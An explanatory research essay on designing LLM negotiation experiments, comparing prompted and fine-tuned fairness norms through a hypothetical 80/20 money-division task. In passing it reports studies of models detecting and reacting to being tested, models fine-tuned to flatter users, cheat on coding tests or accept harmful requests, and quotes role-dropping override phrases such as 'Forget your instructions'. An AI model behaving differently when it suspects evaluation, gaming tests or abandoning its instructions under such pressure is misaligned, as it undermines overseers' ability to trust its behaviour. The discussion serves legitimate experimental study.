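An agent may reject a good offer because it has misunderstood the task. Experimental economists usually ask human subjects a few questions about the rules before an experiment starts. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 12 published papers with language model experiments and found that nearly all of them left such questions out.

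For the 80/20 task, the researcher could briefly quiz the agents on what each party gets without a deal, how many rounds remain, and how much B receives if A gets $65. These questions should go in separate conversations so that they don't affect the bargaining.

But a model can pass a quiz and still play badly. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had six copies of a model play a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Each player started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a disaster destroyed everyone's savings with a probability the researchers varied.

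When the probability was zero, paying in was a waste, but four of the five models still paid in, averaging 18 to 37 units. At other probabilities, the researchers asked the models which of two strategies paid better. Three of the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept paying about the same amount.

Checking for wasteful actions is therefore a better test of whether an agent can play the game than asking it about the rules. In the 80/20 task, the clearest example is an agent that rejects, in the last round, the same division it has just proposed. Suppose 30 of 100 conflicting pairs fail to reach a deal, and in 6 of those pairs the agents' last demands added up to $100 or less. A deal could have met both demands in those 6 pairs, so they failed through confusion or bad timing. Only the other 24 failures can count as evidence of conflict. The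 researcher should apply the same rule to the matched pairs, where most failures will probably come from confusion or bad timing.

Huynh and colleagues' results also suggest a problem with the 52-word instructions, which don't say that the agents want money. With neutral wording and no stated goal, copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 each wasted an average of 18 units when there was no risk. When the prompt added that the player cared only about its own cash, the waste fell to 0.3 units. Without a similar statement, an agent might not treat ending without a deal as a loss. The researcher could tell both agents that they prefer more money to less, and run the comparison with and without that sentence.

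### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Human subjects sometimes try to work out what an experiment is about and behave accordingly. In *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, Zizzo (2009) defines demand effects as changes in behaviour due to cues about what is appropriate. He argues that they are usually a problem only when they push subjects towards the result the experimenter predicts.

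A language model prompted with a view of fairness and a description of two parties with different contributions might infer that the researcher wants a dispute. It might refuse to settle in order to comply, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the failed deal to conflicting fairness principles.

Comparing pairings partly controls for the effect of agents' guesses about the experiment. A desert-based A gets the same prompt whether B is desert-based or egalitarian, so its guess must be the same before the first message. The guesses can differ only after B's messages reveal B's fairness norm.

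To deal with what remains, the researcher can borrow a method from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017). They told people what the experimenters wanted and measured how much this changed their behaviour. In a dictator game, for example, they told some people that giving away more than usual would be a favour to the researchers, and told others the same about giving less. If these requests are at least as strong as any hint in the normal instructions, people's natural behaviour must lie between the two results.

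A weaker version only mentions an expectation. Applied to the 80/20 task, both agents would read that the researchers expect pairs with these instructions to reach a deal more often than usual, or less often. The failure rates might be as follows:

| What the agents read | Conflicting pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers expect more deals | 22% | 3% |
| No hint | 30% | 5% |
| The researchers expect fewer deals | 41% | 9% |

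The smallest possible effect of the conflict is the lowest rate for conflicting pairs minus the highest rate for matched pairs, or 22 − 9 = 13 points. The largest is 41 − 3 = 38 points. Since even the smallest is above zero, a desire to please the researcher can't explain the whole effect, provided the hints are stronger than whatever the agents would have guessed by themselves.

De Quidt and colleagues ran this test on about 19,000 people in 11 tasks. Asking two groups to behave in opposite ways as a favour separated their average behaviour by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. Telling them what the researchers expected separated it by roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Only about 5 percent of people did the opposite of what the researchers asked. The 2018 journal version of *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* concludes that typical demand effects are probably modest. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson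 (2026) agree in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and add that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

That reassurance may not hold for language models, because their developers train them to follow instructions. If a request for a favour made nearly all pairs fail to reach a deal and the opposite request made nearly all of them agree, the bounds would run from about −100 to +100 points, too wide to be useful. The weak hints are therefore more useful here. The method also cannot remove obedience to the fairness instruction itself, because the researcher relies on that obedience to create the disagreement.

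The purpose could also be hidden, for example by having the agents negotiate a delivery date and a warranty too, so that the division of money stands out less. But hiding the design can cause a different problem, as Gui and Toubia (2023) found in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 products at various prices. Raising a product's price also raised the model's estimates of what competing products cost and what the shopper had paid last time. Simulated demand rose and then fell as the price increased, whereas demand among about 1,000 real people only fell. Describing the experiment's design in the prompt improved the model's predictions.

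An agent in the 80/20 task might similarly fill in missing details, imagining two friends when given the egalitarian text and two firms when given the desert-based text. The researcher can state in both prompts that the parties are strangers who will never deal with each other again. In half of the runs, the prompts can also disclose that the researcher assigned the principles at random. If the effect is about 25 points with and without the disclosure, neither imagined details nor a guess about the experiment's purpose is likely to be the main cause.

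### Incompetence and recognition of a test

A more general objection to all simulated games is that language models may not pursue goals consistently enough for their deals and failures to mean much, however carefully the researcher balances the prompts. Two agents might agree because neither can hold out for more, which would give false reassurance about more capable agents. Models may also recognise an artificial game as a test and behave differently than they would in a real negotiation. On this view, researchers learn more by studying one property of an agent at a time than by counting how often agents cooperate in a game.

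The best reply is that the 80/20 experiment does study one property at a time, because it changes only the agents' principles and compares failure rates. If poor play or suspicion of a test adds 3 points to every pairing's failure rate, the difference is still 25 points.

Incompetence has also become a less plausible explanation for a failed deal as models have improved. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' tasks, two copies of a model trade resources that they value differently. Copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 98 percent of the largest possible joint gain when they knew which resource the other side preferred.

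This reply only partly works for incompetence, because poor play may not affect all pairings equally. Matched and swapped pairs can agree on their opening claims, but a conflicting pair has to find a compromise. Agents that are bad at compromise would therefore fail mainly in the conflicting pair, and their failures would look like an effect of principles. The target pair is the best control for this, because its agents also have to compromise to get from $80 and $50 to a deal.

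It is harder to rule out that a deal failed because the agents recognised they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research showing that leading models, when asked, can distinguish records of tests from records of real use well above chance. It also describes studies in which researchers altered models' activations to change their awareness of being tested. This affected safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. When other researchers added or removed explicit remarks about being tested, the answers of open reasoning models changed little, if at all.

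The comparison still holds if agents are equally likely to suspect a test in every pairing. They may not be, because an exchange in which one agent defends merit and the other defends equality looks more like a philosophy exercise than one in which both agree at once. An agent that suspects a test could compromise to seem cooperative, or hold firm to seem faithful to its instruction. The 25-point figure could therefore be too low or too high, and the 30 percent failure rate is a poor forecast for real negotiations.

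Real stakes would reduce this problem. Erdogan and colleagues describe Project Deal, a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for about 70 people. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the people then exchanged the actual goods. A researcher could have two people earn $100 together and let two agents with assigned principles divide it. The money at stake would be real, though the agents might still suspect an experiment.

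## How instructed norms compare with trained norms

A researcher can produce a desert-based agent by giving an ordinary model the 52-word instruction, or by fine-tuning a copy on examples of dividing things by contribution and giving it no instruction about fairness. Both agents may propose $80 for A on the 80/20 record and pass every solo check. Whether researchers can learn anything about trained norms from experiments with prompts depends on how similar the two agents are beyond these results.

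| What should match | A test in the 80/20 task |
|---|---|
| Choices in unlike tasks | Ask both agents to divide working hours or theatre seats instead of money |
| Sensitivity to stakes | Raise the fee for each extra round from $1 to $10 |
| Persistence under argument | Have a scripted egalitarian put the same ten arguments to each agent |
| Survival when the prompt changes | Add an unrelated or contrary system prompt |
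| Readiness to compromise | Compare the lowest amount each agent usually accepts in A's seat |

An instructed norm can't outlast its instruction, so a fair version of the prompt test leaves the instruction in place and adds other text.

### Context and weights

An instruction containing the words "proportional to the amount it brought in" makes answers that fit those words more likely while they remain in the model's context. Training makes the same answers more likely without any such instruction.

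Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for a common kind of training, in which a developer rewards some answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model divides money by contribution 40 percent of the time and equally 60 percent of the time, and the developer gives a reward of 1 for dividing by contribution and 0 for dividing equally. With k at 3, the model divides by contribution 93 percent of the time, and with k at 6 it does so 99.6 percent of the time. A reward gap of only 0.1 has the same effect if k is ten times larger. A slight majority among the people who rate a model's answers can therefore become a near-certain habit.

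A model's trained habits can limit how much an instruction changes its behavior. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, divide 100 units of money with a stranger who had no say. With a neutral prompt, it gave away 46.4 percent on average. A generous persona raised this to 49.1 percent and a selfish one lowered it to 22.1 percent, although the two prompts differed by a single word. A purely selfish player would give nothing, so the selfish persona moved the model only about halfway from its default to pure selfishness. The generous persona raised giving by only 2.7 points, but the default was already close to an even split.

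Training changes a model's default behaviour, and a contrary instruction then has to override the new default. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested contrary instructions on Qwen3-4B, a small model that refuses harmful requests by default. A system prompt ordering it to accept them raised its acceptance rate from 0 to 76.1 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy until it accepted every harmful request, and a system prompt ordering that copy to refuse lowered its acceptance rate from 100 to 26.2 percent. In each case, the instruction changed the model's behaviour about three quarters of the time, so a prompt can evidently override a trained norm in most cases even when the norm is hard to remove completely.

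### The same preferences, prompted and trained

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, compared the two methods in economic games. They wanted one agent that cares only about its own payoff and one with a moral concern, which asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Both preferences fit the formula

value = (1 − κ) · (payoff given what I expect the other player to do) + κ · (payoff if the other player does what I do)

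with κ at 0 for the self-interested agent and 0.5 for the moral one.

For the prompted version, the researchers described each attitude in GPT-4o's system prompt, without the formula or the weights. For the trained version, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked examples per agent. Every example was a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, a step-by-step calculation and the best choice under the formula. The agents then went through 50 sessions, each with six versions of three games:

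- **Prisoner's dilemma in turns.** The second player sees the first player's choice before making its own. In one version, both get 65 points if they cooperate and 25 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 90 and the other gets 10.
- **Trust game.** The first player can invest with the second, who then either shares the gains or keeps them.
- **Ultimatum game.** The first player offers either 50–50 or a fixed unequal split, which ranges from 60–40 to 85–15. If the second player rejects the unequal split, both get 10.

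The table gives the percentage of cases in which each agent made the choice.

| Choice | No instruction | Prompted, self-interested | Prompted, moral | Fine-tuned, self-interested | Fine-tuned, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97 | 66 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Cooperates after the other cooperates | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 89 |
| Invests | 97 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Shares the gains | 95 | 97 | 99 | 55 | 88 |
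| Offers the equal split | 96 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts the unequal split | 92 | 95 | 52 | 56 | 49 |

The second row shows the clearest difference. Once the other player has cooperated, a self-interested player should always defect, because defecting earns 90 points and cooperating earns 65. The prompted agent never defected in this case, while the fine-tuned agent always did. The prompted agent also cooperated 34 percent of the time after the other player had defected, which only loses points. GPT-4o with no instruction did this 2 percent of the time, so the instruction to be self-interested made the mistake more common.

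Lu and colleagues conclude that a prompt adjusts surface behaviour while fine-tuning builds in the logic of a preference. The results from the ultimatum game, the closest of the three games to dividing $100, don't fit this conclusion. The two prompted agents differed by 43 percentage points in how often they accepted the unequal 85–15 split, and the two fine-tuned agents by only 7. A self-interested player should accept 15 points, because rejecting the split yields 10. The prompted self-interested agent accepted 74 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned one never did. Training on two different preferences also produced identical offers, as both fine-tuned agents offered the equal split every time, though for the self-interested one this was consistent with its belief that other players would usually reject 85–15.

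The comparison also favored the fine-tuned agents, which had learned from 400 worked solutions. The prompted agents had a short description and had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room for calculation. Lu and colleagues accept that more elaborate prompts might produce the desired choices, but they would count this as dictating decisions instead of giving the agent a preference. That distinction matters less for the fairness experiment than whether the agent acts on its principle. A more even comparison would put the formula and a few worked examples in the prompt and let the agent reason before it answers.

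Part of the difficulty was that GPT-4o cooperates by default. Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, played the same games almost perfectly selfishly without any instruction. They cooperated after the other player's cooperation about 1 percent of the time and accepted every unequal split. In these models, an instruction to be self-interested would have looked completely effective even if it had no effect, while an instruction to be moral would have had to change their behavior more.

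The fine-tuned agents carried some of their training into very different tasks. Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents set prices for competing firms, using one prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion and another that encouraged competition. The price difference between the two prompts was largest for ordinary GPT-4o, smaller for the self-interested agent and smallest for the moral one. The agents also answered questions about buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. As their trained preferences would suggest, the self-interested agent became less willing to buy the car when its family might be on board, while the moral agent's willingness stayed the same.

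### Carrying a principle into other tasks

An agent told to divide money in proportion to contributions may do so because it has adopted a principle or because it looks for answers that resemble its instruction. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two. The researchers fine-tuned ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, for example that one is incapable or that one is lovable. The models then chose among six replies in situations that tested other things, including how they would cope, what they would remember and how they would explain an event.

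Across the models, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points. Most of this effect remained after the researchers adjusted for how closely each reply resembled the training text. When they gave models the same beliefs as persona descriptions in a prompt, the same adjustment reduced the estimated effect from 0.28 to 0.02, because the prompted models had mostly picked replies that sounded like their descriptions.

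This is a serious worry for instructed norms, although the study concerned beliefs about the self and fixed lists of replies. A researcher can test for it with cases that avoid the instruction's vocabulary. For example, if one gardener dug three beds and another dug one, an agent that holds the desert-based principle should give the first gardener three quarters of the vegetables, even if nobody mentions totals, shares or amounts brought in.

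Trained preferences don't always carry over to new settings either. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models to have a cautious character. Google's Gemma models applied their caution to hours of computer time almost as readily as to money, but less so to saving lives or to another user's money. Alibaba's Qwen models took on the character much less. The study also tested models trained with other methods, directly on lists of gambles. These models often staked their whole budget on the gamble when they were no longer given a list of options. A fairness norm learned from dollar examples might similarly fail when agents allocate hospital beds.

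Other results favour prompts. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared the answers of ten models under prompts for and against each of ten values. Seven models' answers moved in the expected direction or did not move on all ten values, and the other three models' answers did so on nine. These scores don't measure whether the models would give anything up for a value, because they are based only on written answers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tried to fit a model's answers to individual users' values. For users who cared most about stimulation, answers correlated with their profiles at 0.55 when the prompt listed the values most relevant to each question, at 0.27 after fine-tuning and at 0.60 with both. A good prompt can therefore beat mediocre training, roughly the reverse of the comparison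 with GPT-4o.

### Pressure to drop the role

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested how easily a user could get a model to drop its persona. They gave three small open models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, in three ways: a system prompt, activation steering and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning started from about ten first-person statements describing each persona. A larger model answered questions with these statements in its prompt, and the small model was trained to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character and was trained on them.

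The researchers asked each model 500 questions, then repeated them with added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play". A separate program predicted the persona from each answer. Models with only a system prompt often went back to answering like an ordinary assistant. Steering held up well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuning was the most robust method on average.

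In a negotiation, a partner could apply this kind of pressure by writing, "Forget your instructions. What do you really think is fair?" An instructed agent could reasonably treat this as permission to drop its assigned view, while a trained agent has no assignment to drop. But most bargaining partners give reasons for their own position, and the experiment included no such arguments. The program also had to recognise personas such as sarcasm and poetry, which show in the style of almost every sentence, whereas a desert-based agent could change its tone completely and still ask for $80.

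A fine-tuned disposition to cooperate seemed to withstand a contrary prompt in Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *You Only Align Once*. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments from a team game, then put 100 copies into a simulated world where agents need both sugar and spice to survive and can trade with neighbours. Each copy's prompt described it as an exploiter with little regard for trust or fairness. The trained agents completed 91.5 percent of their trades, compared with 21.6 percent for copies without this training that had the same prompt.

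Training may have made the agents better at reaching deals without making them less selfish, so it isn't clear that they were resisting the prompt. Trading keeps an agent alive, so a clever exploiter should trade too. Among the trained agents, 85 percent of deaths were from old age instead of starvation, compared with 13 percent among the untrained ones. The trained agents' ratings of their own altruism, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by only 0.046 from −0.8.

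### How firmly models hold trained norms

Training can produce a deeper norm than a prompt does, but three papers from October 2026 show that this depends on the training. They also show that deep training causes problems for prompts.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models to show habits such as flattering users, cheating on coding tests or mentioning goblins. They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts and tested it under the others. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while some learned under unusual personas appeared mainly when the same persona was in the prompt. The further the training prompt moved a model's activations from their usual state, the less the habit spread, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

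A company that fine-tunes an agent under the prompt "You are a tough union negotiator" might produce an egalitarian norm that largely disappears when somebody changes the prompt. This trained norm would resemble an instructed one in how poorly it survives a new prompt. The habits in the study were simpler than a principle of fairness, but they show that changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a change in its behavior in every context.

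Some combinations of trained values are also more durable than others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained 64 copies of a Qwen model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted a value-violating reply into the conversation and checked whether the model's next answer followed its values again. Models recovered more often when their six values produced similar internal activations, though the rank correlation was moderate (0.43). This suggests that an egalitarian norm might be more durable in a model whose other values support it than in one also trained to reward achievement.

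The same study found that training a model on one value also changes its other values. The researchers trained models on 49 values separately and measured the effects on 66. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between their activations was a better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.45. A researcher who fine-tunes one copy of a model on equality and another on desert therefore can't tell from the descriptions of those values what else the training will change. One copy might also become more patient or more deferential, and either trait would affect the bargaining.

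Dierking and colleagues studied whether training makes a model harder to instruct. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of everyday decisions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, explicit instructions to take the other side gradually stopped working, even on topics the training had not covered.

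When the researchers asked which of two answers expressed the other side's view, the models usually failed on the same questions where they failed to follow the instruction, so they weren't mainly refusing. Extra training on these recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A researcher whose desert-based instruction fails should therefore ask the agent to pick out the desert-based division from a list before concluding that it is attached to equality. The arithmetic in the 80/20 task may make that division easy to recognize, but the problem could appear in a task where contributions are less explicit.

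Experiments with prompts work best in models that can take either side, and strong training towards one side reduces that ability. This creates a selection effect, because the models in which a researcher can most easily create a disagreement may be those with the weakest fairness norms of their own. Those models would therefore be the least like the separately trained systems that worried Stastny and colleagues.

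### Other ways to create the disagreement

Researchers can move closer to trained norms by giving up some control over how the two agents differ.

| Method | What the agents share | What may differ besides the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | All their weights | The tone and associations of the wording |
| Activation steering | All their weights | Other traits that the added direction contains, and coherence |
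| Fine-tuned copies | The weights they started from | Skill, style and other values |
| Separately developed models | Possibly very little | Almost everything |

**Activation steering** changes an agent's behavior without adding an instruction that the agent could quote or a partner could attack. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama's activations under the generous and selfish prompts, picked out the components that differed most and combined them into a direction. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model played other games with a neutral prompt. In a trust game, the model invested 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent when steered toward generosity and 2.8 percent when steered toward selfishness. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the steering wasn't simply raising or lowering every number the model gave.

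The direction, however, seems to have combined generosity with a concern for equality. In the ultimatum game, it made the model offer more but also raised the smallest offer it would accept. The higher minimum suggests a concern for equality, since generosity gives a responder no reason to demand more for itself. A researcher who wants only one of these traits would have to separate them.

Steering can also change an agent's words more than its choices. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, raised a small Qwen model's average gift from $15 to $55 out of $100 by steering it towards altruism. Steering it away from altruism had weaker effects, and strong steering in that direction made it offer more. In another game, the model decided how much to pay someone it had caused to lose $100. The strongest steering tripled its altruism ratings but increased the payment by only half.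 Steering towards forgiveness sometimes made the model sound more forgiving but act less so.

Steering's advantage over prompting depends on the prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks including a lottery and the ultimatum game. Two kinds of steering controlled the model better than a basic persona did, but the gap narrowed when the prompt included six worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

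None of these studies steered a model towards desert. A researcher could look for a desert direction by comparing activations under the two 52-word instructions, but that direction would be derived from the instructed norm, so the steered agent would not be acting on a norm that came from training. A direction also doesn't specify an exact amount such as $80, so the researcher would have to adjust its strength until the agent's divisions followed contributions across several records.

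**Fine-tuned copies** carry the norm in their weights and can start from the same model. In Hsing and colleagues' study of cooperative agents, five agents play a team game in which they discuss whether to cooperate with a rival team and then vote. Teams of five ordinary copies of Qwen3-14B cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds. Replacing one copy with a fine-tuned one raised this to 62.2 percent. Replacing it with the larger model Kimi-K2, given a cooperative prompt, had less effect than fine-tuning, although Kimi-K2 had written the training examples. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a cooperative prompt had a larger effect than fine-tuning.

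The fine-tuned agent's influence came mostly from its arguments. When the researchers allowed it to announce only its vote, cooperation fell from 62 to 38 percent. They had chosen training examples that were both persuasive and cooperative, so the agent had learned to persuade as well as to cooperate. If a researcher trained an egalitarian agent on more persuasive examples than its desert-based opponent received, settlements near $50 might reflect its skill at debating rather than a firmer commitment to equality.

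**Separately developed models** are the real case, but they give researchers the least control. Their default norms can differ, as those of the Chinese and American models did in the repeat of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, but so can everything else that affects a deal. Fine-tuning could help here too. Maiya and colleagues' three models ranked about 150 character traits in fairly different orders before training, with an average correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.87 after all three were trained on the same loving character. A researcher could train models from two companies on the same fairness principle and see how often they still fail to agree. Any remaining failures would be due to other differences between the models.

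### When a prompt is the realistic case

Agents in real use can disagree about fairness because of their instructions, so instructed norms are not always a substitute for trained ones. If a wholesaler writes "pay partners according to the volume they deliver" in its agent's system prompt, and a cooperative tells its own agent to insist on equal shares, the conflict comes from the two prompts. If both businesses use the same company's model, the agents that meet will be two copies with different instructions. Fine-tuned agents would model this situation less accurately, and the main weakness of the 52-word instructions would be that real users write longer and vaguer ones.

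The case for training is strongest when nobody has stated a principle. A model that developers have trained, perhaps unintentionally, to treat equal shares as the normal outcome may ask for $50 without explaining why. A partner that divides money by desert could mistake this for greed, much as Stastny and colleagues' learning agents mistook a different norm for cheating. An instructed agent has its principle in its prompt and can state it in its first message, so the other agent can look for a compromise. Prompts may therefore make normative disagreement easier to notice and resolve.

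Experiments with prompted norms may also mislead about how firmly agents hold trained norms. Fine-tuned characters resisted instructions to drop their role better than prompted ones did, and training models towards one view made them worse at adopting the other. Both results suggest that these experiments underestimate how often trained norms prevent a deal. The evidence is weak because neither study measured concessions. An agent that can't be persuaded that equal shares are fair could still accept $60 because it prefers that to nothing. Prompted agents could instead be more stubborn than trained ones.

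### Running the same pairings both ways

The decisive test is to run the four pairings of the 80/20 task twice, once with prompted copies and once with fine-tuned copies of the same model. Hsing and colleagues ran a similar comparison of prompted and fine-tuned agents in the same teams, but those agents were trying to cooperate and did not hold rival principles.

The training examples need as much care as the instructions:

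1. **Write matched examples.** Both copies should see the same division problems, with answers of the same length and tone that differ only in the principle. The examples should cover money, time, space and goods, but not the records used in the experiment.
2. **Leave out bargaining.** If the examples show an agent rejecting offers, its later rejections are no longer a finding.
3. **Make the model answer.** In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, training on reactions as the model's own replies moved its untrained choices by 22.0 percentage points, while the same sentences on a worksheet moved them by 11.2. Having the model divide things is therefore likely to work better than having it read about fairness.
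4. **Vary the system prompt.** Training with no system prompt and with several ordinary ones should make the norm less dependent on any one of them.
5. **Train a neutral copy.** The prompted agents should run on a copy that the researcher has fine-tuned for the same length of time on problems where both principles agree. Otherwise, a difference between the two versions could be a side effect of fine-tuning itself.

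The researcher then gives both versions the same solo checks, preferably including the method of working back from choices to preferences, and runs the negotiations. The failure rates might look like this:

| Source of the principles | Matched pairs | Conflicting pairs | Effect of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Fine-tuning | 5% | 45% | 40 points |

In this invented example, prompts reproduce the direction of the effect but understate its size by 15 points. Detecting a difference of that size 80 percent of the time would take about 180 independent runs of each pairing in each version. The researcher should also repeat the fine-tuning with several different sets of examples, just as they should test more than one wording of an instruction.

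Two further pairings would help explain a difference. In the first, a prompted desert-based agent meets a fine-tuned egalitarian, and then a fine-tuned desert-based agent meets a prompted egalitarian. If the prompted agent gives up more of the $30 gap in both arrangements, agents hold instructed norms less firmly than trained ones. In the second, the fine-tuned egalitarian also receives the desert-based instruction, which would show directly how much of a trained norm a prompt can override.

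The result will depend on how long the researcher trains the copies, since a few more passes through the examples could turn a mild preference into a rigid one. It is therefore better to save several versions during training and run the pairings with each. If the prompted agents usually accept $54 in A's seat, and the fine-tuned ones accept $52 early in training and $70 at the end, then the instruction has about the same effect as fairly light training. The researcher can then measure the lowest offers that commercial models accept with no fairness instruction and see which saved versions they most resemble.
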